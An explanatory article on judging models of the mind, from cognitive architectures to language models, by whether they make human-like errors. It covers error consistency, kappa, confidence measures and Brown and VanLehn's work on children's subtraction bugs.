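# Judging models of the mind by whether they make human mistakes

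## What it means to judge a model by its mistakes

Cognitive modelling studies the mind using computer programs that imitate it. A psychologist with a theory of how people remember, reason or choose writes the theory as a program, runs it on the same tasks that volunteers do in the laboratory, and compares the results. Many researchers think this comparison should include the wrong answers themselves as well as the number of right ones.

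Suppose two programs attempt the same 100 problems and each solves 80, as does an average person. Nearly all of the 20 problems the first program fails are ones that most people get wrong. The second program solves those easily but fails on 20 that almost everybody finds easy. Despite the equal scores, someone who wants to know how people solve such problems has good reason to study the first program and distrust the second. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) made the same point about machine vision in *Beyond accuracy*, arguing that researchers can conclude that two systems use a similar strategy only if they fail on the same inputs, not just the same number of them.

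The two programs are invented, but real systems can closely resemble the second one. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 standard psychological tasks to 54 language models, programs that produce text by predicting the next word. One task was to repeat a list of digits. With nine digits in the original order, the models were right 75% of the time and people 33%. With three digits in reverse order, the models were right 61% of the time and people 96%. The list stayed in front of the models while they answered, so these figures are weak evidence of how much a model can hold in memory. They do show that the version that was harder for people was easier for the models.

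### Programs that model a mind and programs that perform

A cognitive architecture is a program with fixed mechanisms for memory, learning and choice, which its builders offer as a model of the human mind across many tasks. Dawson's textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?* follows Allen Newell, one of the founders of the field, in separating the structure that processes information, which hardly changes, from the knowledge it processes, which changes all the time. A researcher who wants to model mental arithmetic or driving supplies the knowledge that the task needs and leaves the mechanisms unchanged, so the same mechanisms must account for how people do both.

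In *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016) survey 84 of an estimated three hundred cognitive architectures. They borrow a division of artificial intelligence into four aims: systems that think like humans, think rationally, act like humans, or act rationally. A system meant to think like humans should make the errors that people typically make in the same situation, while one meant to think rationally should reach consistent and correct conclusions whatever the task. The same mistake can therefore count for one program and against another. A calculator that gives 54 for 7 × 8 is faulty, but a model of a child learning the times tables would be a poor one if it never gave a wrong answer.

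*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) describes the characteristic mechanisms of three architectures that come up often. ACT-R gives every stored fact a level of activation, which governs how quickly the program can retrieve it, and chooses among competing if-then rules by how useful they have proved. When Soar cannot choose a next step, it treats that as a smaller problem, solves it, and keeps the solution as a new rule. CLARION combines explicit rules with practised tendencies to act, and each level can train the other. Researchers have also used CLARION to simulate people's confidence in their answers.

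Matching human data matters more for some of these systems than for others. *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (2026) points out that ACT-R was designed to model human behaviour, whereas Soar was only inspired by it. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, describes both as infrastructure for cognitive models and AI agents. A mistake that people don't make therefore counts more against an ACT-R model of a memory experiment than against a Soar program written to control a robot.

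Developers trained language models on enormous amounts of text, without designing them around a theory of memory or choice. Psychologists became interested when the models did well on tasks from the psychology laboratory, and *Language models and psychological sciences* places them in line with the associative networks that psychologists had long used as models of thought. But the models behaved like people only in some ways. Binz and Schulz (2023), in *Turning large language models into cognitive models*, recall an experiment in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had to choose repeatedly between options and learn which gave the best rewards. It earned more than people did, but it stuck with options that had already rewarded it instead of exploring as people did, and it stopped improving after a few trials while people kept learning.

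Binz and Schulz tried to remove the discrepancy by training. They fed written descriptions of experiments to LLaMA, a language model from Meta, and fitted a final layer to predict volunteers' choices. On one gambling task they measured regret, the difference between the best available reward and the reward from the chosen option. People's average regret was 2.33, while LLaMA's was 7.21 before the extra training and 2.38 after it. The adjusted model also predicted human choices on two tasks better than models that specialists had written for those tasks. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) extended the method to 160 experiments in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. Their model, Centaur, is now the usual example of a language model proposed as a model of the mind.

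### Three questions

Arguments about models of the mind tend to confuse three questions: how well the system performs, how closely its behaviour resembles people's, and whether it works by the same process. Answering one does not settle the others. For example, a pocket calculator multiplies better than any person, but it doesn't behave like a person or use the same method.

Two early conversation programs show that similar behaviour can come from different processes. In 1972, psychiatrists could not reliably distinguish conversations with PARRY, a simulation of a person with paranoid schizophrenia, from conversations with paranoid patients. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, imitated a therapist by fitting pieces of the user's sentences into templates. Weizenbaum never meant the program to understand anything, but some users were hard to persuade that they were not talking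 to a human.

*What Is Cognitive Psychology?* describes the gap in terms from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same output for the same input, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure, built from the same basic operations. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, observe that the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, checks only for weak equivalence. They also think Pylyshyn's stronger standard is too strict for any comparison between a brain and a language model. They rename it "hard equivalence" and use "strong equivalence" for a looser match on features of the process, such as trial and revision, so the phrase can mean quite different things in papers written forty years apart.

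Errors are behaviour, so they belong to the second question, but researchers study them in the hope of learning something about the third. Geirhos and colleagues explain that shared errors are necessary for a shared strategy but do not prove one, so a difference in errors is stronger evidence than a match. Their example is Quicksort and Mergesort, two standard methods for putting a list in order, which go through different steps but return the same list every time. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), a reply to the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi, similarly argues that a neural network should behave as people do if it is a good model of human cognition, but that behaving as people do does not make it one. The reply adds that neural networks often fail to meet even the first requirement, since they can reach high scores without reproducing the errors that people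 make while learning.

A mismatch is therefore stronger evidence than a match, but it is not conclusive, because a program could use a human method on knowledge that no human has. Similarly, someone who grew up abroad will miss different questions in a pub quiz from the rest of the table, but this doesn't mean they have a different kind of mind. Before reading much into a mismatch, a researcher has to check whether the program and the people had the same knowledge to work from.

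### The levels at which errors can match

The claim that a model makes the same mistakes as people can mean at least five things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

The coarsest measure is the error rate, the share of problems that the system gets wrong. The two programs at the start both match people's error rate perfectly, so we can conclude little from the error rate alone.

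Judging a model by its mistakes also means comparing how its error rate and people's change across conditions. In the Stroop task, a person names the ink colour of a printed colour word, and does slightly worse when the two conflict, as when "red" is printed in blue. The models that Hou and colleagues tested also did worse with conflict, on a version in which a written label replaced the ink. Conflict lowered human accuracy from 98% to 93% and the models' average accuracy from 93% to 56%, so the models matched people in the direction of the effect but not in its size.

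Comparing only the direction of an effect can also hide errors in a condition where people make hardly any. In the 2-back task, people or models read a sequence of letters and report whether the current letter matches the one two places earlier. Some non-matching letters are lures, which appeared recently but not two places earlier. Both people and models accepted lures as matches more often than they accepted ordinary non-matching letters. But the models also accepted 33% of the ordinary ones, against 7% for people. The models' extra errors on lures looked like human confusion, but the models were also failing at the task more generally.

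A stricter test is whether the model and people miss the same items. The two imaginary programs differ in this respect. The comparison has to be corrected for luck, because two solvers who each get 80 problems out of 100 right will both be right or both be wrong on about 68 of them even if their mistakes are unrelated. Geirhos and colleagues made such a correction for people and image-recognition networks that classified the same 160 line drawings. People agreed with one another well beyond chance about which drawings were hard, but the corrected agreement between people and networks was close to zero.

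Two solvers can miss the same item but give different wrong answers. When the word and its colour conflicted in the Stroop task, the models gave the word instead of the colour on 38% of trials, and people did so on 4%. Much of that gap exists because the models made more errors of every kind. But this error also made up a larger share of the models' errors, about five in six by these averages, compared with a little over half for people.

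*Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) has a clearer case, because the coarse score improved while the mistakes still differed from people's. Two methods for making language models forget as people do brought the models' memory span, usually measured as the longest list of digits recalled perfectly, closer to the human figure. But with one of the methods, 87% of the models' wrong answers still had the right number of digits, compared with 55% of people's. A typical wrong answer from a model was the whole list with one or two digits changed in the middle, a mistake people seldom make.

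The first four levels are nested. A system that gave the same answer as a person to every problem would also miss the same items, show the same effects and have the same error rate, but matching a person on those three measures would not guarantee the same answers. Confidence, the fifth level, is separate because people attach it to right answers as well as wrong ones. It is part of metacognition, a system's monitoring and control of its own thinking. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about a third of cognitive architectures include metacognition.

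To match people in confidence, a model must match them in both overconfidence and confidence discrimination. Overconfidence is the amount by which average stated confidence exceeds the share of correct answers. On a set of two-choice general-knowledge questions, Hou and colleagues measured it at 20 percentage points for the models and 7 for people. Confidence discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.71 and the models 0.57. Neither measure can replace the other, because a solver that is too sure of all its answers can still discriminate well if it is surest when it is right.

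The figures from Hou and colleagues call for some caution. They are averages over models with downloadable weights, many of them small, and include none of the leading closed systems. The human volunteers mostly did the original tasks, under time pressure, and none did the text versions given to the models. Among the nine largest models that answered without a separate reasoning stage, the excess Stroop effect nearly disappeared, but the excess of false alarms on the 2-back task did not. The figures are better evidence that a model can match people at one level but not at another than they are of how any current model behaves.

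### Four views of what errors are worth

Researchers who accept all these distinctions still disagree about which comparison matters. Some hold that errors reveal mechanism, because a right answer looks the same however the solver reached it, while a wrong one often shows something of the method. Others hold that performance matters, because people who rely on a system want correct answers, not a copy of human mistakes. Centaur's builders aim for broad prediction, with a single model that predicts what people will do across many tasks, where most existing models cover only one. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, that researchers must examine mechanism as well as behaviour. They point out that an aeroplane flies by entirely different means from a bird, and so cannot explain how a bird flies.

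## How the similarity of errors is measured

Researchers who work with cognitive architectures usually compare averages. They run the model many times, calculate its share of correct answers in each part of the experiment, and compare that with the human share. *A Cognitive Modeling Approach to Strategy Formation in Dynamic Decision Making*, for example, ran 18 ACT-R models 160 times each and compared each model with people over 12 blocks of 20 trials.

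The comparison used two measures. Correlation measures how closely the model's scores rise and fall with people's, with a maximum of 1. Root-mean-square deviation measures the typical size of the gap between the two sets of scores. It is the square root of the average squared difference across conditions.

Correlation and deviation can give conflicting results. Suppose people get 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of answers wrong in four conditions of increasing difficulty. A model with error rates of 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% correlates perfectly with them, though its error rate is 40 points too high in every condition. A model that gets 25% wrong in every condition has a deviation of only 11 points, but difficulty has no effect on its error rate. A paper that reports only one of the two measures can therefore hide a serious failure.

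Both measures also leave out which items the model and people got wrong. A model could match people's error rate in all four conditions while missing none of the items they missed. Averaging over people also hides how each person learned. If volunteers each grasp a rule suddenly, but at different times, their average score rises smoothly, and a model that learns gradually will fit the curve even though no volunteer learned that way.

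### Error consistency

Error consistency compares two observers, each a person or a program, item by item. The researcher records only whether each answer was right. Observed agreement is the share of items on which both observers were right or both were wrong.

This share has to be corrected for chance. If the observers' accuracies are p and q, and their errors are independent, both will be right on a share pq of the items and both wrong on a share (1 − p)(1 − q). The expected agreement is the sum of the two. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) gives a value of 0.905 for two observers who are each right 95% of the time. Agreement on 90% of items is therefore slightly below chance for these two, although it would be well above the 50% expected of two observers who are each right half the time.

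Cohen's kappa, which social scientists have long used to compare people who rate the same material, subtracts the expected agreement and divides by the largest value that the difference could take:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 0 means the observers share as many errors as expected by chance. A κ of 1 means they are right and wrong on exactly the same items, and a negative value means they tend to fail on different items.

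Take two observers who each get 80 of 100 items right. Expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they have 12 errors in common, each has 8 more that the other does not share, so they disagree on 16 items and agree on 84. Then κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.5. Other numbers of shared errors give the following:

| Errors in common | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | −0.25 |
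| 4 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.84 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1 |

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret κ by imagining an observer who copies another's result, right or wrong, on some items and answers the rest independently. When the two are equally accurate, κ equals the proportion of items copied. In the example, copying half the items would reproduce 10 of the other observer's errors, and chance would add about 2 more, for a total of about 12 shared errors.

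Correcting for chance can matter a lot. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), people and Google's Gemini 3 Pro each answered about 82% of 500 questions about collections of documents correctly, but κ between them was only 0.24. These figures imply that they shared roughly 34 of the 90 or so mistakes each made, compared with 16 expected by chance. The paper concludes that people and AI agents solve "fundamentally different subsets" of the questions. That seems too strong, since both must have been right on about 350 of the 500, but most of their mistakes were on different questions.

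### The limit that accuracy sets

Kappa only partly corrects for accuracy. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 items right and a person gets 80. Their agreement is highest if the person also gets wrong all 5 items that the model gets wrong. They then agree on 85 items, 80 that both get right and 5 that both get wrong. Expected agreement is 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.77, so the highest possible κ is (0.85 − 0.77) / 0.23, or about 0.35.

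A model that makes no errors has a κ of 0 with anyone who makes some. Two perfect solvers have no κ, because the formula would divide by zero. A model's accuracy therefore limits how far κ can vary, although Athreya and Malladi describe κ as free to vary whatever the accuracy. A κ of 0.3 might come from a model that shares nearly every error it makes, or from one that could have shared many more.

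Klein and colleagues suggest using material on which people are right about half the time. Then κ equals the proportion of copied results, whatever the model's accuracy. The model's accuracy still limits how high κ can go, however. A model that is right on 95% of such items cannot score above 0.1, because copying more of people's results would require it to make more errors. The easiest precaution is to choose items on which the model and the people do about equally well, and to print both accuracies next to κ when that isn't possible.

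### Which wrong answer

Kappa also treats all wrong answers as equivalent. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2024) describes two hypothetical image classifiers of almost equal accuracy, one that mistakes bears for cats and another that mistakes them for books. If they fail on the same pictures, κ between them is 1.

The older remedy is a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each correct answer and a column for each answer given. Bears taken for cats are counted in one cell and bears taken for books in another. Xu and colleagues compare two such tables row by row, after removing the correct answers, which would otherwise make any two accurate systems look alike. Since the tables hold only totals, the two systems need not have worked on the same items, and researchers can reuse old studies for which only the table survives. But as Geirhos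 and colleagues objected, the totals don't show which items each system got wrong, so two systems could each mistake ten bears for cats without mistaking any of the same bears.

When both observers did the same items, Xu and colleagues recommend misclassification agreement, which applies Cohen's formula to the answers themselves, using only the items that both got wrong. Suppose the 12 shared errors in the earlier example were on questions with four options, and the observers chose the same wrong option on 9 of them. Observed agreement is 9/12, or 0.75. If each observer's wrong answers are spread evenly across the three wrong options, they would match by chance a third of the time, and the corrected score is (0.75 − 0.33) / 0.67, or about 0.63.

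Chance agreement is harder to estimate here than for κ. Xu and colleagues estimate it from how often each system gives each answer across all the shared errors. With four equally popular options, this gives one in four instead of one in three, because the calculation doesn't exclude each question's correct answer from the possible mistakes. Two unrelated systems would then score about 0.11 instead of 0. With the sixteen categories common in image experiments, the discrepancy is negligible.

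Systems may also favour certain options regardless of the question. To allow for this, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) shuffled each model's wrong answers among the questions, keeping the number of times it had chosen each option. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku had chosen the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 questions they both got wrong, or 67%, compared with 31% after shuffling. The paper warns that some shared errors may reflect faults in the test. On one question, all four models chose option D when the answer key gave B.

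*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) goes further by estimating a separate chance rate for each question, based on how often other models give the same wrong answer to it. Agreement between two models on a wrong answer then counts for little if most models tend to choose that answer. This correction may remove too much for a comparison with people, because a wrong answer that tempts nearly everybody is often what a psychologist wants a model to reproduce.

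The measured similarity also depends on the denominator. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which used HELM, a large collection of tests, two language models typically gave the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions that both got wrong. They did so on about 24% of the questions that at least one of them got wrong.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduces CAPA, which extends error consistency by using the probability each model gave to every option, rather than only the answer it chose. CAPA counts agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones. After correction for chance, CAPA and the measure with a separate chance rate for each question ranked pairs of models almost identically, though CAPA's values were higher. People don't usually give a probability for every option, so a researcher comparing them with a model this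 way has to substitute something else, such as the share of volunteers who chose each option.

Even among people, agreement about which items are hard doesn't always come with agreement about the wrong answer. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) analysed experiments in which volunteers named objects in distorted pictures. When the distortion was moderate, people agreed on which pictures were hard to about the same extent for blur as for random noise. But when two people were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer much more often with noise than with blur.

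### The human ceiling

A κ of 0.24 is hard to judge without knowing the human ceiling, which is how well two people would agree on the same questions. Athreya and Malladi calculated it for ten people who had identified objects from 80 black silhouettes. The average κ over the 45 possible pairs was 0.489, and individual pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. A model that scored 0.45 against these people would agree with them nearly as well as they agreed with one another, though 0.45 looks poor on a scale that runs to 1.

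Some researchers therefore divide the model's score by the human one. Xu, Dickens and colleagues do this separately for each kind and degree of distortion, because human agreement falls as pictures become harder to recognise. They leave out pictures so distorted that people were only guessing, because there is no human agreement for a model to match.

Dividing by the ceiling does not remove the limit that accuracy sets on κ. If two people who are each 80% accurate have a κ of 0.5, the model with 95% accuracy can reach at most 0.35 against either of them, or 70% of the ceiling, even if every mistake it makes is one the person also made. In earlier comparisons of people with vision models, Klein and colleagues found that the people were closer to one another in accuracy than the models were to them, so higher values of κ between people were to be expected.

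A researcher with ten volunteers can score the model against each of them and average the results, or score it once against the whole panel. If the panel is represented by the share of people who got each item right, the choice makes hardly any difference. Athreya and Malladi tried both methods on 45 models, and the results never differed by more than 0.013. In the panel version, κ is a rescaled covariance between the model's results and the share of people who were right, so it is high when the model fails on the items that many people fail. When they scored each person against the other nine, the average was 0.487, almost the same as for pairs of people, but the range narrowed to between 0.313 and 0.616. The ceiling is an average, so the most typical of the ten people exceeded it, and a model can do the same without being more humanlike than a person.

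A model can also be scored against the panel's most common answer. If three people are each right on 80% of items and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right on about 90%. The majority vote removes mistakes that only one person makes, so a model that always matches it will make fewer mistakes than any of the three. This score still differs from accuracy, because a model loses a point for solving an item that most people get wrong and gains one for making their usual mistake.

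A model can also match the average person much better than it matches individuals. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) had a language model answer in place of particular volunteers. Its average answers correlated at 0.77 with the human averages across 133 items. But its largest errors about individuals tended to come on the items where people differed most, as would happen if it had given everyone the average answer. The correlation supports a claim about people in general, but gives little reason to trust the model's prediction for any one person.

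### How many trials it takes

A κ from a small experiment is imprecise. In the example with 100 items and 12 shared errors, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.29 to 0.71 around the estimate of 0.5. Chance alone could make the κ values of two models tested on those items differ by 0.2.

Klein and colleagues recommend estimating the interval by bootstrapping. The researcher draws a new set of trials at random from the original set, allowing repeats, recalculates κ, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. In their simulations, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines that an influential study had reported. When they reanalysed that study, the gap held up, but many differences between vision models did not.

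They advise collecting at least 1,000 trials per observer, with accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%. Near-perfect accuracy causes bias as well as imprecision. A small sample may by chance contain no errors by one of the observers, which makes κ zero however similar the two are. Measuring agreement on the wrong answers takes still more data, since only shared errors count, and in the example these are 12 items out of 100.

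### Predicting single choices

Error consistency requires a right answer, and many psychological tasks have none. When a volunteer chooses between two slot machines, neither choice need be a mistake. Researchers can instead ask what probability the model gave to the choice that the person actually made. The negative log-likelihood is the sum, over all trials, of minus the natural logarithm of that probability, and lower is better. Suppose a person chooses left and then right:

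- A model that gave 0.8 to left and then 0.6 to right scores 0.22 + 0.51 = 0.73.
- A model that gave 0.99 to left and then 0.01 to right scores 0.01 + 4.61 = 4.62.

A model that gave each option a probability of 0.5 every time would score 1.39, so a model that is nearly certain and wrong even once does worse than one that never favors either option.

Cognitive architectures seldom produce such probabilities directly, but a researcher can estimate them by running the model repeatedly. If the model goes left in 700 of 1,000 runs, the probability of left is about 0.7. Stocco, Mitsopoulos and colleagues (2024) urge other researchers to do this in *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood*. They found that none of 15 journal papers on ACT-R from the previous two years used likelihood to evaluate a model. They argue that likelihood puts choices and response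 times on a common scale, which correlation and squared error cannot do. It also lets the researcher give less weight to measurements known to be noisy, while squared error treats every data point alike.

A model's likelihood score depends on the number of trials and on how predictable people are, so it is mainly useful for comparing models on the same data. A model with more free parameters can often get a better score without being any closer to the truth, so researchers usually penalize extra parameters.

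When people rarely make mistakes, a good score may be little evidence that a model predicts those mistakes. Suppose people answer 95% of two-choice questions correctly. A model that always gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 has an average log loss of 0.20 per question, far better than the 0.69 for a coin toss, but it can't predict which questions people get wrong.

### Confidence

Overconfidence depends only on average confidence and the share of correct answers, so very different systems can be equally overconfident. Suppose two systems are each right 70% of the time and have an average confidence of 80%. The first always gives 80%. The second gives 86% when it is right and 66% when it is wrong. Both are overconfident by 10 percentage points, but only the second system's confidence helps a user find the mistakes.

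Type-2 AUROC, the usual measure of confidence discrimination, measures this difference. The researcher picks a cut-off, counts every answer above it as confident, and works out the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that are confident. Plotting the two shares against each other for every cut-off gives a curve, and the AUROC is the area under it. This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The constant system scores 0.5 because every comparison is a tie, while the varying system scores 1.

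A calibration curve groups answers by stated confidence and plots the share that were right in each group. The usual summary, given by Fleming and Lau (2014) in *How to measure metacognition*, is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, averaged over all the answers. The constant system has a single group, with 80% confidence and 70% accuracy, so its calibration error is 0.01. The varying system is always right when its confidence is 86% and always wrong when it is 66%. Its calibration error is 0.14, much worse than the constant system's, even though the constant system's confidence is useless for finding mistakes.

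Fleming and Lau also describe the Brier score, which combines calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and the varying system scores 0.14 against the other system's 0.22. If a paper reported only one of these measures, either system could look better, or the two could look the same, depending on the measure.

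Type-2 AUROC also tends to be higher on easier tasks, which is a weakness when a model and people differ in accuracy. Psychologists address this with meta-d′. In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well an observer tells two kinds of stimulus apart. Meta-d′ is the value of d′ that would produce the observed pattern of confidence if the observer used all the available evidence when judging each answer. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the efficiency of those judgments. A ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence behind the answers was lost when the observer judged them.

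*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on large sets of human data from two-choice tasks. Type-2 AUROC and meta-d′ both rose steeply as the task became easier. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ removed most of this effect but overcorrected slightly.

The measures also need many trials. When Rahnev calculated each one separately from the odd and even trials, the two results correlated at 0.86 on average with samples of 100 trials but only 0.42 with 50. Even with 400 trials, the reliability of people's ratios from one day to another was only 0.42. A researcher who finds that a model's ratio differs from one person's should therefore check how much that person's ratio changes from day to day.

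A model and a person could match exactly on all these confidence measures and still doubt different answers. Both could be 10 points overconfident and have a type-2 AUROC of 0.7, yet be unsure about entirely different questions. To check whether they doubt the same answers, researchers have to compare their confidence question by question, as error consistency does for right and wrong answers.

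## The case for errors as evidence of how a mind works

Different methods can reach the same right answer. To work out 52 − 37, an American pupil usually borrows ten from the 50, while pupils in some other countries learn to add ten to both numbers. Someone else might count up from 37, and a calculator subtracts in binary. They all get 15, so a psychologist who sees only the answer cannot tell which method produced it.

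If a child writes 25, there are fewer possible explanations. None of those methods leads to 25 without a slip, but a child who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column will write 25 every time. The same child will write 57 for 81 − 38 and 242 for 306 − 148. That rule accounts for all seven digits in the three answers, including the six that are wrong.

The best argument for studying errors is that they can help researchers choose between theories. Any theory of how people subtract has to produce right answers most of the time, so right answers seldom help with that choice. Theories that predict the same right answers often predict different wrong ones.

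Engineers who study accidents in power stations and aircraft have reached a similar view. Grant (1997), in *Cognitive Architecture for Modelling Human Error in Complex Dynamic Tasks*, quotes the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen as saying that "successful performance does not validate a model" and that only tests of its limits and errors can. Rasmussen also liked the philosopher Ernst Mach's remark that "knowledge and error flow from the same mental source". If Mach was right, a good model of a skill needs no separate part for making mistakes, because the mechanism behind the skill should produce them too.

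### Comparing the steps

From the 1950s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote programs meant to solve problems by the same steps people use. They asked volunteers to think aloud while working on logic problems, and compared the transcripts with the steps of their program, the General Problem Solver. A program that found a good proof by a route no volunteer would take failed as a model of human thinking. In Pylyshyn's terms, Newell and Simon wanted strong equivalence, where the program follows the same procedure as a person, and not just weak equivalence, where it produces the same outputs.

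Transcripts take a long time to collect and analyse, and young children are often poor at describing what they do. Wrong answers are much easier to collect and can carry some of the same information, because a wrong answer depends on the steps that led to it.

### Bugs in children's subtraction

In the 1970s John Seely Brown and Richard Burton built BUGGY, a program that diagnoses pupils' mistakes in subtraction. They used the programmer's word "bug" for a faulty procedure that a child follows consistently, usually a small variation on the correct one. BUGGY divides subtraction into small skills, such as borrowing from the next column, and has faulty versions of each. It substitutes these faulty versions, alone or in combination, and looks for a substitution that gives the child's answers on the test.

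Brown and VanLehn (1980) explain in *Repair Theory* that diagnosing a child with a bug means predicting which problems the child will get wrong and every digit of the wrong answers. The researchers accepted a bug only if it generated the child's answers to an entire test. They set aside slips, where a child who knows what to do accidentally does something else.

A well-chosen problem can separate many bugs at once. These are the answers that five of the bugs in their catalogue give to 306 − 148:

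| Procedure | What the child does | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct borrowing | Borrows from the 3 by way of the 0 | 158 |
| Smaller-From-Larger | Takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column | 242 |
| Zero-Instead-of-Borrow | Writes 0 wherever the top digit is too small | 200 |
| Borrow-From-Zero | Changes the 0 to 9 but takes nothing from the 3 | 258 |
| Stops-Borrow-At-Zero | Adds ten to the 6 without taking it from anywhere | 168 |
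| Borrow-Across-Zero | Skips the 0 and borrows from the 3, twice | 68 |

A child with any of the last three bugs would get 52 − 37 right, because the problem doesn't involve borrowing from a zero. The diagnosis therefore predicts which problems the child will get right as well as which they will get wrong.

By 1980 BUGGY and its successor, DEBUGGY, had analysed the work of thousands of pupils, and the catalogue contained 89 bugs. But the catalogue didn't explain why children have these bugs and not others. Brown and VanLehn called it an ad hoc theory "by design", because they had described the bugs in the most flexible language they could find.

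### How repair theory generates the bugs

Brown and VanLehn tried to explain such errors with repair theory. They assumed that a child knows only part of the correct procedure and follows it until the next step is impossible, which they call an impasse. A computer program would normally stop there, but a child improvises a way round the impasse, which they call a repair.

They wrote the correct procedure as twelve rules and generated incomplete procedures by deleting a rule. Suppose the missing rule is the one that tells the child to borrow when the top digit is too small. On 425 − 283, the child takes 3 from 5 and writes 2, then has to take 8 from 2 and cannot. Four repairs give four different bugs:

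- Skipping the column leaves a gap in the answer, 2_2.
- Giving up leaves just the 2.
- Swapping the two digits gives 262, which is Smaller-From-Larger.
- Going back to counting, and reasoning that nothing is left when someone takes eight apples from two, gives 202.

Researchers had seen children do all four. The repairs are general ways of dealing with an impasse, and the theory allows any repair to follow any impasse. So if Brown and VanLehn add a repair to explain one bug, they must also accept the results of using it at every other impasse. For example, some children who run out of digits in the bottom number go on subtracting its leftmost digit, so that 7654 − 31 becomes 4323. A repair in which the child looks to the right for a usable digit explains this. But if children used the same repair when borrowing from a zero, they would reduce the column they were trying to increase, and nobody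 had seen a child do that.

Brown and VanLehn's theory has to generate the bugs that children show, but not bugs that they never show. Without the second requirement, a program that listed every possible procedure would pass. They use "star-bugs" for procedures so absurd that experienced diagnosticians think no child will ever follow them, after the asterisk that linguists put before impossible sentences. One star-bug borrows correctly across a zero but cannot borrow from a nonzero digit, even though schools teach that first.

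To exclude such procedures, the theory restricts which rules can be missing and assumes that children reject some repairs because the result looks wrong. For example, it assumes they check that an answer has no gap in the middle. This check excludes a star-bug in which the child borrows and then leaves a gap, but it also excludes the first of the four bugs above, which real children show. Brown and VanLehn could have accounted for that bug by turning the check off whenever it was inconvenient, but they refused because a theory with that much freedom could fit any set of bugs.

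The theory generated 33 procedures, of which 21 were known bugs, one was a star-bug, one was correct subtraction and ten had not yet been observed. The 21 known bugs made up about two thirds of the procedures it generated, but less than a quarter of the 89 bugs. The abstract's claim that the theory generates the observed bugs and no star-bugs is therefore much too generous. The paper's discussion section describes the shortfall more frankly, as "rather severe".

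A better sign is that some of the predictions came true. In September 1979 only 16 of the 33 procedures were known bugs. Over the next three months researchers found five or six of the others in children's work (the paper's counts differ by one). The authors could also raise the total to 43 bugs by letting impasses occur under nine extra conditions. But they had picked the conditions to fit the data and didn't know how many star-bugs they would produce, so they left the extension out.

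The theory also predicts how a child's bugs should change. Some children show one bug on a test and a different one a few days later. If they still have the same gap in their knowledge but have forgotten the repair they used, the two bugs should be different repairs of the same impasse. For example, a child might switch between Stops-Borrow-At-Zero and Borrow-Across-Zero, but not from either to Borrow-From-Zero. In 1980 the evidence for this was only anecdotal. Brown and VanLehn also planned to look for pauses when children made repairs, which they thought could support strong equivalence between the program and the child.

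Many of the missing bugs probably come from the way children learn. In one bug, the child always borrows from the leftmost digit, giving 427 for 733 − 216. A child who has practised borrowing only on two-digit numbers cannot tell "the leftmost digit" from "the next digit to the left", because in those problems they are the same digit. Deleting rules from a correct procedure does not capture this kind of misunderstanding. VanLehn later developed a theory of how pupils learn such procedures from teaching in *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition* (1983).

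### Strategies in children's addition

Subtraction bugs are fairly stable procedures, but children learning to add move between several methods. A common early method for 3 + 6 is to count out three fingers, count out six more, and count all nine. Later, many children start from the larger number and count "6, 7, 8, 9". Psychologists call this the min strategy, because the smaller, or minimum, number determines how many steps it takes.

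When the psychologist Robert Siegler asked young schoolchildren how they had solved each addition problem, they described several strategies. For years the evidence had suggested that they nearly always used one, the min strategy of counting up from the larger number. Their average times rose in a straight line with the smaller number, as that theory predicted. Siegler notes that this held for groups and individual children, in Europe and North America, and in standard and special education. The theory was still wrong, because the averages had concealed the mixture of strategies.

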